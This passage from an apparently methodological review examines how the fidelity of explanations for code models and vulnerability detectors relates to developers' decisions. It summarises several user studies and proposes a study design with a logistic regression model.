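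Khati and colleagues conclude that the models reason differently from people. That may be right, particularly for models with only 110 million and 400 million parameters, but agreement could also be low because CodeQ or the participants were wrong about the model. The participants had no way to test their guesses, so whether they agreed with CodeQ is not evidence for or against its fidelity. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare CodeQ with another explainer or use a realistic development task.

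Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 people, most of them graduate students, and asked them to rate fidelity directly. Unlike the team's test of FeatureSHAP with inserted text, the survey had no known right answer. Participants looked at six examples, each showing an input, GPT-4.1-nano's output and highlights with percentages. The question on "faithfulness" asked whether the most intensely highlighted parts were also the ones that mattered most to the output. The median answer was 4 out of 5.

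People cannot judge fidelity this way, because it depends on what the model would do with other inputs. For explainers that use a simple surrogate model, as LIME does, *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) measures fidelity as the share of slightly altered inputs on which the surrogate and the original model give the same or similar outputs. Nobody can work out that share by looking at one highlighted input. People can judge plausibility, which the paper calls alignment. Most readers would therefore rate the wrong highlight as faithful for the invented detector that reacts to "legacy".

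People can help test an explanation's fidelity by predicting the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. The observer predicts with and without the explanation, and better predictions with it show that it contains real information about the model. This is better evidence of fidelity than a rating, though not of usefulness.

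Ratings of usefulness have a similar problem. Vitale and colleagues asked participants whether the highlights would help them accept, modify or reject an output, but participants didn't have to make that decision. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others. Researchers could test whether this happens by planting errors in the code that implements unhighlighted requirements.

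Satisfaction ratings can still be related to performance. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who were more satisfied with their practice session tended to make smaller errors later. The correlation was −0.39, so satisfaction accounted for about 15% of the variation in error. Satisfaction with the AI agent had almost no relationship with error (−0.07). The correlation for practice does not show that satisfying explanations improve performance, because people may enjoy practice more when they are doing well.

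### Why fidelity and usefulness diverge

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it a common mistake to confuse an explanation's faithfulness with its usefulness. One reason they differ is that a developer sees the explanation but not whether it is faithful. Suppose two detectors flag the function `legacy_copy`, one because it calls `strcpy` and the other because of its name, and each detector's explanation tool highlights `strcpy`. Only the first highlight is faithful, but the developer sees the same screen in both cases and will make the same decision. Faithfulness can help only over many cases, if it makes the explanations for right and wrong verdicts look different. Faithful highlights for the second detector would fall on names, and the developer could learn to distrust its warnings.

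An accurate explanation of the model's output may also be irrelevant to the developer's decision. A developer checking a completion wants to know where the code is wrong, and learning that Codex gave similar probabilities to two equally good variable names doesn't help with that.

A faithful explanation of a flawed model can mislead. If the detector correctly flags a vulnerable function but highlights its name as the explanation, a sensible developer may dismiss the warning and leave the bug in place. Token probabilities can also mislead when a model is confident and wrong. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examined the least confident tenth of the tokens in each generated program and found that confidence in these tokens did not reliably separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use many software libraries,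 two models were more confident in these tokens when the program was incorrect, so displaying the probabilities accurately would have made the wrong code look safer.

Plausible explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In Kaufman's experiment on assertions, some comments left out a condition that the assertion checked. One described the result as sorted and containing elements from both lists, but did not mention that the elements had to be unique. Programmers judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with these incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment. That difference was not significant, but they did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale up to 5). An incomplete comment may contain no false statement for readers to notice.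 Exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy over no comment either, and programmers took about 20 seconds longer with them.

Finally, an explanation can be accurate and relevant without showing the developer what to do. In the completion experiment, one participant did not know whether to delete a highlighted token, add something to it or rewrite the whole line. FeatureSHAP's scores have the same problem. A requirement in the prompt may score near zero because the model ignored it, in which case the code needs fixing, or because the model would have met it without being told, in which case the code is fine. HiLDe avoids this problem by attaching specific replacements to each highlight.

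### A study that would measure the link

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested several explainers for image classifiers in three scenarios and measured how well people came to understand the model. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), fidelity scores poorly predicted how much an explainer helped. On two of the three datasets, explainers with higher fidelity tended to help people less. On the third, a large collection of everyday photographs, no explainer beat the baseline.

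These correlations need cautious interpretation because each explainer contributes only one data point. With six explainers, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could miss even a fairly strong relationship.

None of the studies of code models covered here relates measured fidelity to developers' performance. The completion experiment compared only two kinds of highlight, and they differed in much more than fidelity. Kaufman's study comes closest, because it systematically varied the quality of the comments and included a condition without them. But the comments described the assertions, so the study tested whether their accuracy about the code matters, not their fidelity to the model.

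A suitable study could use one vulnerability detector and 40 functions, half of them with correct verdicts. For every function, the researchers would produce highlights of equal size with five explainers, one of which picks tokens at random. They would score fidelity by replacing the highlighted code with valid alternatives, and plausibility by comparing the highlights with lines that security experts had marked. Each developer would judge 20 functions, with the explainers rotated so that every function appeared equally often with each explainer. Some functions would also appear with only the verdict, to test whether any of the highlights helped.

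Scoring individual highlights gives 200 fidelity values instead of five. Let *F* be a highlight's fidelity, *P* its plausibility, and *C* equal 1 if the detector's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. With *p* as the probability that the developer decides correctly, the analysis of the decisions made with highlights could be

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁F + β₂P + β₃C + β₄(F × C) + β₅(P × C) + person + function + explainer

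The effect of fidelity is β₁ when the detector's verdict is wrong and β₁ + β₄ when it is right. The corresponding effects of plausibility are β₂ and β₂ + β₅. If plausible highlights persuade developers to accept the verdict whether or not it is right, β₂ will be negative and β₂ + β₅ positive. If faithful highlights help developers catch the detector's mistakes, β₁ will be positive. An analysis without the two interaction terms could average opposite effects to nearly zero and make it seem that neither property matters.

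The study would also need cases in which fidelity and plausibility differ. If the detector always flagged code for sensible reasons, the faithful highlights would also be the plausible ones, and the analysis could not separate their effects. The researchers could create such cases by training the detector to react partly to an irrelevant cue, such as "legacy" in a function's name. They would then also know the true reason for some of its verdicts, instead of inferring it from a fidelity score.

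The study would need roughly 100 participants, more than most studies of developers have. A within-subjects study needs about 26 people to detect a rise from 70% to 80%, and testing whether the effect differs between right and wrong verdicts takes about four times as many. Kaufman recruited a similar number, 86 programmers.

Researchers could first test the design on simulated developers, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests for evaluations of usefulness. For example, a simple program could accept every warning whose highlight includes a risky function call and reject the rest. If faithful highlights don't improve even this program's decisions, developers probably can't learn much from the highlights in the chosen cases. An improvement would show only that the highlights contain usable information, since real developers may skip or misread them.
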